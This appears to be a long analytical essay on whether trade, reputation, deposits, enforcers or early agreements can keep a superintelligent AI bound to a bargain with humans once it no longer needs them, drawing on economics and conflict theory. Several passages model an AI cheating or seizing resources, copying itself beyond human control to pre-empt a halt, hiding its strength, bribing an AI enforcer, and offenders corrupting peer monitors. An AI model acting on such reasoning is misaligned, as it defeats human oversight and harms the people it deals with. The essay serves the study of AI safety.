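The patience that makes an AI a good trading partner also makes it more willing to invest in replacing the humans it trades with. Suppose that human work is worth 1 unit a year to the AI, and that for 5 units it could build machines that would bring it 1.5 units a year without human help, starting next year. An AI that discounts the future by 20% a year values the extra half unit a year at 2 in total, which is less than the machines cost, so it keeps trading. An AI that discounts by 5% values it at 9.5, so it builds the machines. With B = 2 and no hazard, both AIs would be patient enough to keep a bargain that had no end. The example leaves out what the AI could seize once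 it no longer needed people, which would make building the machines more attractive.

An AI that sets the date will almost certainly know it. This rules out the case most favourable to humans, in which the AI keeps its word even in year T because it cannot tell that year T has come. People would also be wrong to estimate the hazard from how quickly machines have replaced workers in the past, when nobody was trying to make all of them unnecessary at once. The AI's purchases may be better evidence, since it would have to buy most of the steel, chips and electricity for its own factories from people until those factories were running.

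## Value that fades, and humans who can stop early

The running example assumes that human work keeps its full value until year T and then loses it all at once. An AI that replaced people one factory at a time would need them a little less each year. The example also assumes that humans are safe if they withhold their work, since both sides then get 0. But an AI strong enough to take people's farmland could do so whether or not they worked for it. Without these assumptions, humans have to ask how long a shrinking gain from cooperation can give the AI a reason to keep the bargain, and whether to stop its growth before that gain runs out.

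### A gain that shrinks every year

A gain that falls by the same percentage every year never reaches zero, so there is no last year. Backward induction can still start in the first year when the gains still to come are worth less to the AI than the extra it would get from cheating.

Suppose human work is worth 1 unit to the AI in year 1 and 2% less in each later year, and the AI discounts the future by 1% a year. In any year, the gains still to come are worth about 33 times that year's gain. If the AI can take only what people hand over, the extra from cheating shrinks along with the gain. With B = 2, that extra always equals the current year's gain, so the AI never has a reason to cheat. The bargain can last forever, although both sides get less and less from it. It would fail only if the gain lost about half its value or more every year.

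Land doesn't become less valuable to the AI just because the people living on it become less useful, so suppose that cheating adds 1 unit in whatever year the AI does it. The AI's yearly gain from the bargain falls by 2% a year. By year 174 it has fallen to about 0.03, and all the gains still to come are worth slightly less than 1. Even a promise of supplies forever wouldn't stop the AI from cheating then, so humans withhold supplies from that year on. That leaves the AI with no future supplies to lose by cheating in year 173, and the same reasoning rules out the bargain in every earlier year, back to year 1. If the gain fell by 1% a year, the induction would start in year 389 but would still reach year 1.

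A slower decline delays cheating only if something else stops the unraveling, such as doubt about the AI's type or about the date. An AI that expected people to keep supplying no matter what would wait until year 228 to cheat, when the next year's gain would no longer make up for putting off the prize.

### Teaching slowly

People might be able to control how fast their usefulness fades. To replace them, the AI first needs things they have, such as chip factories, machine tools and the know-how of the people who run them. If they handed these over slowly, they could ask for something in return at each step.

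*Relational knowledge transfers*, by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2017), models a similar problem between people. An expert can train a novice who has no money and can pay only out of what he earns with his new skills. No court will enforce a promise to pay for lessons, and the novice can leave at any time with what he has learned. The expert could teach him everything in a day, but she would then get nothing, because he would have no reason to pay her afterward.

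Suppose a fully trained novice earns 100 a year, and he and the expert both discount the future by 3% a year. In the first year, the expert can teach him enough to earn 97 and hold back the rest. At the start of the second year he has 100 in the bank, including interest. The remaining lessons would raise his earnings by 3 a year forever, which is also worth 100 to him, so he is just willing to pay all his savings for them. The expert can do better by spreading the lessons over three years. The novice then earns about 94, 97 and 100 over the three years, and she collects 97 in the second year and 100 in the third.

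Each extra year brings the expert one more payment, but she has to start the novice with less knowledge and wait longer for the money. With these figures the best length for her is 34 years. In the first year she gives him, for free, enough knowledge to earn about 37, which is 100 divided by the mathematical constant e. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule. Until he knows everything, his earnings grow by 3% a year and he hands them all to her.

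This is good for the expert but wasteful overall. Her share is worth about 1,210 on the first day and his about 1,220, but his work would have been worth about 3,330 if she had taught him everything at once. The more patient they are, the greater the waste. If both discounted the future by 6% a year, the training would last only 17 years. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, add that an apprentice who is free to leave also works inefficiently hard in return for training.

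Humans and an AI could copy this arrangement up to a point. It doesn't unravel, even though both sides know when it will end, because the expert receives a payment with each piece of knowledge she hands over. She wants nothing more from the novice after the last lesson, but humans would still want the AI to leave their land alone. By teaching slowly, humans could earn decades of medicines and machines, but after the last lesson the AI would have no more reason to spare them than it has after year T in the basic case.

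Other differences make it harder for humans to set the pace. Unlike the novice, who can learn only from the expert, an AI could work out much of what people know by itself. It might also take the factory when it left, whereas a novice takes only what he has learned. The expert also has no competitors, but an extension in the 2013 working paper of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* has several experts compete for novices, which speeds up the teaching. In the outcome best for the novices, every expert teaches everything in the first year and earns nothing. Countries and companies that competed to supply an AI would be under similar pressure.

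The working paper also describes a case in which the expert keeps some leverage after the last lesson. Suppose the novice's skills are worth 20% less without a trademark or factory that the expert owns. He then pays her up to 20% of his output every year, forever, because he would lose that much by leaving. For an AI, the equivalent would be something it needed permanently and could neither seize nor copy.

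### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni asks more broadly whether trade alone can keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources such as land, energy and materials. With human help, the AI's output is proportional to the share it keeps. Without that help, the same resources yield only a fraction as much, and this fraction is the AI's independence.

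An AI with an independence of 60% could keep all the resources and produce 60% of its maximum without people. If it gave people a third of the resources in return for their help, it would produce 67%, so it would rather trade. An AI with an independence of 70% would refuse that trade because it would produce more alone. In general, an AI that cares nothing for people will never give them a larger share than 100% minus its independence.

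Humans need a large enough share of resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI technology lets people get three times as much out of the same resources, they need a third. Trade can then keep them at their old standard of living only while the AI's independence is below two-thirds. If the technology makes resources ten times as productive, they need a tenth, and the limit rises to 90%. Their share must also be large enough to support their work and institutions, which in Mohseni's examples takes 5% of resources.

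The AI's capability doesn't affect the limit. An AI a thousand times as capable would gain a thousand times as much from human help, but it would also produce a thousand times as much without that help. So growth in the AI economy helps keep people valuable only if it reduces the share that people need.

Even when a deal good for both sides is possible, the AI may not offer it. If the AI has most of the bargaining power, it needs to give people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is more. Mohseni follows one possible path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their old standard when independence reaches about 34%, although a deal good for both sides remains possible until 67%. He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Such a deal was possible in 62% of them, but trade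 between humans and an uncaring AI produced it in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

Competition can push the terms either way. If several AIs bid for human help, they will offer more for it, but never more than the help is worth. If several identical groups of people can supply the same help, each gets only what it would have without a deal. People who wanted to hand over their know-how slowly would therefore have to do it as one group, or through whoever controlled something the AI couldn't buy elsewhere.

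Mohseni's standard is stricter than survival, so people could fall below it and still be trading with an AI that keeps its word. In the example with a limit of two-thirds, an AI with an independence of 70% still gains from human help and would give up to 30% of resources for it. Mohseni also assumes that independence rises with capability, and that human help arrives all at once when people get the share that supports their work. If people kept finding new tasks that the AI needed done, independence might never reach the limit.

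The model drops the assumption that humans are safe if they withhold what they have to offer. If talks fail, they may be left with much less than they had before AI, because the AI can outbid them for energy or take their land. Their best choice may then be to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

### Stopping while it is still possible

Humans who foresee this might halt the AI's growth while they still can. Mohseni examines this choice in a two-period model. In the first period, humans make a deal with an AI that still needs them. They can then halt its growth, which preserves the deal, or let it become more capable and more independent and then bargain again.

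The table uses the figures from Mohseni's example, in which the AI cares nothing for people and becomes fully independent in the second period. People's payoff before AI was 0.63, and their highest possible payoff is 1. The AI's payoff is its output.

| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans halt and keep the first deal | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| The AI grows and gives humans 30% of resources | 0.95 | 70 |
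| The AI grows and gives humans nothing | 0.13 | 100 |

Both sides would prefer the second outcome to a halt. But once the AI no longer needs people, any land or energy it gives them reduces its output, so it would give them nothing. Humans foresee this and halt, and the AI ends up with less than a hundredth of what it could have had. The same would happen to an AI that sincerely wanted to offer 30% but couldn't bind its later self to the offer.

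Mohseni's commitment proposition generalises the example. If humans would halt at one level of the AI's later independence, bargaining power and ability to harm them, they would also halt at any higher level. If the AI could commit in the first period to giving humans a later share, they would halt only when no deal could leave both sides at least as well off as halting would. But someone would have to enforce that commitment against an AI that may outthink them.

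A moderately caring AI can make wasteful halts more common than an uncaring one does. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power in the same example. With an uncaring AI, humans halted wastefully in 65% of cases. When the AI gave human welfare a weight of 80% in its decisions, they did so in 86% of cases, because the first deal was so good that they had more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight was close to 100%. These percentages also depend on how the model measures the two payoffs.

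### The same problem between states

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. Fighting destroys things, so some division of what is in dispute should leave both sides better off than a war would. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers was that states may be unable to commit to it. A state that is growing stronger, for example, cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause this commitment problem and two others that Fearon had described separately.

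The speed of decline matters, as a simple example shows. Two states share an income of 1 a year for two years. A war in the first year would destroy a fifth of the income in both years and give the rest to the winner. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. If it waits, its rival will need to offer it only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 next year, which is what it could expect from a war then. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's income, the declining state would get only 1.16, so it attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could expect 0.48 next year, and a large enough payment now would keep the peace.

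This is another argument for transferring power to AI slowly. If people's position weakened a little each year, the AI could compensate them each year for what they were about to lose. But the payments would help only if people could keep them. A declining state that received a full year's income would be no better off if its stronger rival confiscated the money the next year.

More knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent the conflict. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which went to war as it became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Similarly, a test that showed an AI was the ordinary type would give humans a stronger reason to halt it.

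### Why a foreseen halt gives the AI a reason to act first

Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state won't start a war, because peace lets it grow stronger. An AI whose power is growing would likewise do well to wait. But if it expects humans to halt it, waiting will no longer make it more powerful.

In the two-period example, the AI gets 0.76 if humans halt it and 100 if it becomes independent. Suppose it could try to prevent the halt, perhaps by copying itself to computers that humans don't control, and would get nothing if it failed. The attempt would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 0.8%. If it expected humans to let it grow, it would have no reason to take the risk.

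*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a related choice. The AI earns 1 unit in each period, discounts the future by 1% per period, and faces a 1% chance per period that humans will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, its expected future is worth about 50. If it seizes control, it earns nothing in the current period and takes a one-time loss, but humans can never shut it down. Seizing control is worth 99 minus that loss, so it is the better choice for the AI if the loss is below about 49.

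Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the AI would need a better than even chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. He also proves that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, and both sides know this, no stable peace is possible, since humans who expect an attack will shut the AI down first.

A halt, unlike a shutdown, leaves the AI running. In Saklakov's model, an AI that was certain of earning 1 unit per period forever would have no reason to attack, even if humans never let it earn more. Mohseni's AI has a strong reason to attack because its output could grow more than a hundredfold. The danger of announcing a halt therefore depends largely on how much the AI expects to gain from further growth. An AI that wanted only a limited amount might accept a halt that left it enough.

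Humans could try to remove the AI's motive by promising never to halt it. But they would give up their last protection, and the AI would have as much reason to doubt their promise as they have to doubt the AI's. Each side might also misjudge the other's strength. Fearon describes how, before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had reason to correct the Russians, but they wouldn't have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to fight could have spoiled the plans. If an AI hid its strength in the same way, humans might not discover it until it was too late to halt the AI.

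### Treaties with Native American nations

The US government dealt with many Native nations first as trading partners and military rivals, and later from a position of overwhelming strength. The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) explained this change in *Raid or Trade?* by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. If one side's weapons improve, for example, fighting costs it less, and it becomes more likely to take land rather than buy it.

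The broad pattern fits. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the 1994 article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States to about 1830. After that, warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the turning point around 1840 and connects it with the standing army created during the Mexican War. Settlers who wanted land had usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but the army then took over much of the fighting.

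The government also seems to have used its military superiority to pay less for Native land in treaties, as Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force*. This resembles Mohseni's result on bargaining power, in which the weaker side's terms worsen while the two sides are still making deals.

Trade probably mattered too. According to an article from the Independent Institute, the fur trade was profitable and war was costly, which favored negotiation. We can't tell from the counts of treaties and battles how much of the change came from the declining value of trade and how much from the declining cost of war.

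The number of treaties is also a poor measure of good faith. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) argues that relations with Native peoples were mostly exploitative and coercive even when they stopped short of war. The United States justified the forced removal of the Cherokee in the 1830s with a treaty that only a small Cherokee faction had signed.

The comparison with AI has other limits. Settlers mainly wanted land, so Native nations' value as partners was never their chief protection. The United States also included settlers, traders, states and officials with different interests, some of whom opposed removal. A single superintelligence might have no such internal opposition, but it might also want much less of what people have than settlers wanted of Native land.

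### Foreign investors and their mines

The economist Raymond Vernon called a similar reversal in business the "obsolescing bargain". A government that wants a mine but lacks the money and skill to build one has to offer a foreign company good terms. Once the company has paid for the mine and local engineers have learned to run it, the company can't take the mine away, and the government can raise taxes or nationalise it.

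This is close to the bargain with an AI. Garicano and Rayo apply their model to joint ventures in developing countries, where a local partner could break the agreement and set up on its own. The partner has reason to stay as long as the technology it has yet to receive is worth more than leaving. Companies that expect the bargain to worsen can likewise hold back some technology.

The stronger side doesn't always take everything. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco, the oil company that American firms had built there, in stages between 1973 and 1980, and it compensated the owners. It had good reason to pay them, because it still wanted their expertise and their help selling the oil, and they had a powerful government behind them. Once the AI needed nothing from humans, they might have no comparable leverage and no other country to move their business to.

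The return of the Panama Canal is a better example of a promise kept when the weaker side could not have enforced it. In treaties signed in 1977, the United States agreed to hand over the canal by the end of 1999, and it did so on the last day of that year. But the United States gave up little that it still badly needed, it kept the right to defend the canal's neutrality, and other countries were watching whether it would keep its word. A superintelligence that no longer needed anyone might not have to care whether others trusted it.

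### Horses after the tractor

Writers on AI often use horses as an example of a weaker side that becomes nearly useless. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still pull a plough, but for most farmers their work was no longer worth the cost of feed and pasture. Comparative advantage did not save the horses' jobs, and it might not save human wages for the same reason.

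Horses never had a bargain with their owners, though. They couldn't refuse to work until farmers promised them a pasture, and they couldn't foresee the tractor or stop anyone from building it. Their owners could also shrink the population simply by breeding fewer foals. People can organise, own property and halt the development of a machine that would replace them, if they act while they still have the power.

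Many horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. In Mohseni's terms, they depend on their owners' care, since the owners no longer need their work. He finds the same two patterns in biology. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Where mitochondria survive, most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, leaving the host in control.

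## Arrangements that could hold past the last day

Uncertainty can keep an ordinary AI to the bargain only until it recognises year T. To protect people from then on, an arrangement has to give the AI something to lose in year T and every year after.

### Deposits and hostages

The AI could leave a deposit with someone who returns it only if the AI keeps its word. Salizzoni and colleagues have worked out how large such a deposit must be and when a player should pay it. In their scheme, players repeat a game for a known number of rounds. After seeing what everyone did in a round, each player decides whether to pay a sum to a neutral intermediary, who returns the money without interest after the last round. The first player to cheat or skip a payment loses everything they have paid in, and the others stop cooperating for good.

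Only the AI can cheat in the running example, so only the AI needs to make a deposit. In year T, the last year, it gets 2 by cheating and 1 by keeping its word. If keeping its word also returns a deposit of 1, the two choices are equal, and a slightly larger deposit makes keeping its word the better one. Humans can then supply the AI in year T. Their threat to withhold that year's supplies deters cheating in the year before, and so on back to year 1. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma the deposit must at least cover the gain from cheating in the last round, however long the game is and however patient the players are.

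The AI has to pay the deposit before year T, because a deposit paid after the last exchange can't deter anything. But money that earns no interest loses value to an impatient owner, so the AI does best to pay late. Suppose T = 100 and the AI discounts the future by 5% a year. Waiting would cost it about 0.99 units if it paid the whole unit in year 1, but only about 0.07 if it paid half in year 98 and half in year 99. This assumes that both sides know T. Humans who thought the end might come early would want the money sooner, which would cost the AI more.

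Salizzoni and colleagues also describe earlier work on deposits and hostages, much of it about climate agreements, in which each party hands over a single stake before play begins. A hostage needs to be valuable only to the party that gives it up, so its holder has less reason to report cheating that never happened than someone who stands to receive a forfeited deposit. For example, a ruler who held a rival's son as a guarantee of peace gained little by harming the boy. But an AI has few natural hostages, since it can replace a copy of itself by making another. It would have to offer something it could not rebuild or move, in a place where humans could destroy it.

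A larger temptation also requires a larger deposit. If B = 100, the AI needs 99 on deposit in the last year. In the main version of the scheme, players never deposit more than they earn that round, so an AI that earned 1 a year would have to deposit all its earnings for 99 years.

In the scheme, the players stop interacting when the game ends, but an AI that got its money back at the end of year T could take people's land the next day. The intermediary would therefore have to keep the money and pay the AI an income for as long as it left people alone. If the land were worth 1 unit a year to the AI, the income would have to be at least 1. At 5% interest, that requires a fund of 20 units, which is the AI's whole gain from the bargain over twenty years. If the AI later found a use for the land worth 3 units a year, the fund would have to be 60, and humans could no longer make the AI add the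 other 40.

The intermediary must see what both sides do, keep the money safe and stick to the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". They suggest that a smart contract, a program that releases money under fixed conditions, could serve as the intermediary. They leave open what happens if the intermediary might fail.

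If a superintelligence put down a deposit that it would lose by cheating, it would be very good at getting the deposit back. Suppose it would gain 1 by cheating. A deposit of 1 is enough to cancel that gain if the AI is sure to lose it. If the AI has a 90% chance of recovering the deposit by force, hacking or persuasion, it risks only a tenth of it, so the deposit has to be 10. If the chance is 99%, the deposit has to be 100, and if the AI is certain to succeed, no deposit is large enough. Once the AI could overpower humans, it would be certain to recover a deposit held by any court, bank or computer network that humans run.

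### Someone who always has a future

Many organizations get good work out of people who are about to leave. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that people with finite careers cooperate more when they belong to an organization that never ends, because their careers overlap.

Suppose everyone stays in an organization for two years, so there is always one junior and one senior. Each year the junior can do a job that costs her 1 and brings the senior 3. If she refuses, the next junior won't help her, so she gives up 1 this year to get 3 next year. Nobody has to work in their own last year, and there is always another junior, so backward induction has no place to start. Cremer finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves more generally that such an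 organization can come close to any outcome that benefits all its members, if lives and overlaps are long enough. Unlike Benoît and Krishna's theorem for finite games, this result doesn't require the stage game to have more than one equilibrium.

New members prevent cooperation from unraveling only if the organization itself has no last day. In the example, suppose everyone knows that the organization will close after year 50. The junior of year 50 will never be a senior, so she refuses to help, and cooperation unravels back to year 1. Humanity also gains new members as children replace their parents, but its bargain with the AI still ends at T, because human work has stopped being worth much to the AI. People born later will have no more to offer than their parents had.

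The AI could have successors too. A system that expects its developer to replace it might protect its reputation for the sake of a successor that shares its goals, much as a shop owner might before selling the shop. After T, though, a reputation among humans is worth nothing to any successor. To matter then, the reputation would have to be among others whose cooperation the AI still needs, probably other AIs.

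### Other AIs as observers

*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026) is an interview with the chief of staff of the AI company Mechanize, who thinks AIs should be able to earn wages and own property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. Humans could live on rents and dividends without doing any useful work. He expects AIs to leave human property alone because they depend on the same property system.

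His comparison is Alaska, where people own property worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. They don't, he says, because people everywhere would realize they might be next and would have less reason to work or invest.

Assadi then imagines three groups of AIs, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If C took everything humans owned, A would worry about its own property. Filan objects that A still does useful work, so the others could exclude only those who do none. Assadi replies that A will also become obsolete one day while still owning its savings, and will then be where humans are now. This resembles the organization of juniors and seniors, with humans as the first members to retire. Barnett's hope for a norm against harming weaker agents rests on the same fear of being overtaken.

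The observers could protect humans even if humans' property was small. Suppose the strongest AI would gain 1 unit a year by seizing that property and gains 50 a year from working with weaker AIs. If seizing it carried more than a 2% chance that the weaker AIs would refuse to work with the strongest AI from then on, it would do better to leave people alone. Assadi points out that the weaker AIs wouldn't have to refuse, because they could become more expensive to hire instead.

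All this depends on the observers treating the AI differently after the betrayal, and they may have no reason to. If they already think it is the ordinary type, they expect it to cheat humans at T and learn nothing when it does. They also know that it will deal fairly with them for as long as they are useful or dangerous to it, so they can still rely on it during that time, even if it betrays everyone who is helpless.

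If the observers thought there was a 60% chance that the AI was committed, seeing it betray humans would reduce that to zero. AIs that expect to remain its equals could still keep trading with it, because it would never gain by cheating them. The betrayal would matter to AIs that expect to become useless to it. With L = 1, they would supply it in their last useful year at 60% but not at zero. If they and the AI both know when that year will be, their bargain with it would unravel too. The betrayal would also matter to any partner that has to trust the AI where it can't check what the AI does. So humans get the most protection from observers who expect to be in their position one day.

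Filan suggests that if AI progress eventually stops, the best AIs would never become obsolete and would have nothing to fear from a norm against the useless. Assadi answers that they would still need the weaker AIs' work. Filan notes that the best AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which makes conquest more attractive to AIs than to people. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, though both agree that how easily a threatened AI could do so is an open question. Assadi also thinks small, cheap models may always be best for some jobs.

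In the earlier interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) asks whether reputation could replace law in trade between humans and AIs. Salib replies that reputation matters a lot in the economy, but builds on law. Groups that rely on reputation alone tend to be small and close, with the same people making small deals with each other repeatedly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, likewise describe the threat of exclusion as powerful in small groups, where members can observe each other accurately, and note that large groups know less about past behavior. Filan guesses that the informal arrangements in his own life work about 80% of the time. In the running example, that would be enough if L were at most 4.

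A few superintelligences that watched each other closely might be more like the small group, but they would still have to be willing to shun one of their own. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) studies groups that expel members who defect. If the others would rather keep the group large, expulsion hurts them too, so they might not carry out the threat. The paper shows that expulsion can still sustain cooperation, even when the number of rounds is finite.

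Other AIs could in principle punish the betrayal of humans, even if they didn't care about humans and punishing it left them worse off. They would need a shared rule that anyone who betrays a partner becomes an outcast. But a rule that covered only partners who are still useful would serve the AIs nearly as well, unless they feared becoming useless themselves. A single superintelligence with no rivals would face no such punishment.

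### Taxes and payment in advance

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reaches a hopeful conclusion without relying on reputation or goodwill. It starts with humans who can punish an AI for stealing, then weakens their position step by step. When the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals nearby, people can take their work elsewhere, so the AI takes only as much each year as they will tolerate. When it has no rivals, it taxes people as a ruler would, leaving them enough to keep producing. It doesn't trade fairly in either case, because it always gains more by taking goods without paying.

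Suppose the AI gets 2 in a year in which it takes everything and only 1.2 in each later year, because people then produce less. If it taxes people instead, it gets 1.6 every year. Taking everything gets it 0.4 more this year but 0.4 less in every later year, so it prefers the tax if it values next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's. According to the paper, a superintelligence would probably be patient because, unlike a person, it has no natural lifespan.

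But if the last year, T, is known, the AI takes everything in that year. Whether the tax survives until then depends on why people produce less after a theft. If they do so because they expect another theft, they will also produce less in year T, whatever the AI did before. The AI then gains nothing by holding back in the year before T, so it takes everything that year too, and the tax unravels like the bargain. If they produce less because the theft ruined their tools and skills, as the paper also suggests, the AI still has a reason to hold back until year T.

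Patience also helps only while people produce more for the AI than it could get from their resources without them. If it could work their land and mines itself for 1.7 a year, taking everything would gain it 0.4 now and 0.1 in every later year, and a patient AI would have more reason to do so than an impatient one. The paper rules this out by assuming comparative advantage, which fails at T. It concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't flee and are dealing with an impatient AI. That is right while their work is valuable, but after T a rival AI would have no more use for refugees than the AI they were fleeing.

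The paper's last case, the payment in advance described earlier, also depends on what people can offer. Suppose the goods are worth 1 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 0.9 by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. It will pay in advance only if it values the next period's goods at 90% of today's or more. As it learns to do without people, the 0.9 approaches 1, and eventually any AI that discounts the future will refuse to pay.

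People might sell in advance whatever the AI would otherwise gain by cheating them. In the running example, the AI gains 2 by cheating in year T and people lose 1. If it paid them 1.5 before they supplied, both sides would come out 0.5 ahead, even if people were certain that it would cheat. Such a deal needs no trust, but it works only if the AI's gain from cheating, B, is larger than people's loss, L. When the AI gains 2 from something that costs people 99, no price suits both sides. The AI would also have to pay in a form it couldn't take back, such as medical care that people have already received. It wouldn't pay for land that it could simply occupy, because people can't withhold land the way they can withhold their work.

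The paper also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. It suggests that people could bribe such an AI to pollute less if the agreement weren't too costly to define and enforce. But the bribe wouldn't work if the AI wanted nothing that people own.

### Terms that humans fix early

Humans have the most to bargain with while they can still halt the AI's growth. They could allow further growth only in return for a guarantee covering the years after T. Mohseni recommends building such commitments early, because later ones will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. In his interview with Filan, Salib similarly suggests that humans could give the first highly capable AIs the right to make contracts and own property, on condition that the AIs accept rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. He thinks an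 AI might trade the chance of a larger gain for a safer position, depending on how it rated its chances in a conflict.

An early agreement must still be enforceable later. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people and doesn't care about them will leave them as well off as before AI only if someone can impose a large enough loss on it. As a fraction of what the AI could produce, that loss must be larger than the share of resources people need. If people need a tenth of resources and an enforcer can destroy a fifth of the AI's output, the guarantee holds. If the AI's output then grows a hundredfold while better technology reduces people's needs to a hundredth of resources, the same damage is only 0.2% of output, and the guarantee fails unless the enforcer has also grown stronger.

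Humans could hardly keep pace with a superintelligence, so the enforcer would probably be another AI. In year T, people have nothing left to offer it. The AI they want to restrain gains 1 by cheating and can offer the enforcer half of that to let it cheat. An enforcer of the ordinary type will accept. Mohseni concludes that lasting laws only "move the alignment question to the enforcer". If the enforcer is an AI, the outcome depends on whether it cares about people. If the law is a constraint built into the AI, that is a form of alignment, and people would have to read the AI well enough to know that the constraint was still there. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the outcome depends on whether the people who control it care about everyone else.

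An enforcer can still improve people's chances, because they suffer only if both AIs fail them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is committed and an 80% chance that the enforcer is loyal. If these chances are independent, people have a 90% chance of fair treatment. That is enough for them to supply the AI in the last year if L is 9. If L is 99, the enforcer must be 98% likely to be loyal. But if the same flaw in training would make both AIs disloyal, the enforcer adds little or no protection.

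Using many AIs to police each other raises the same difficulty. In Mohseni's model of competing AIs, those that leave people nothing die out if the expected penalty is larger than the share that the others leave. But if the monitors come from the same population, offenders report nobody, so the expected penalty falls as they spread. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave people 10% of all resources and the expected penalty starts at 20%. Once offenders make up half the population, the penalty has fallen to 10%, and if they spread further, they take over. Mohseni therefore advises drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, which will be hard if a few developers train all the strongest AIs on much the same data.
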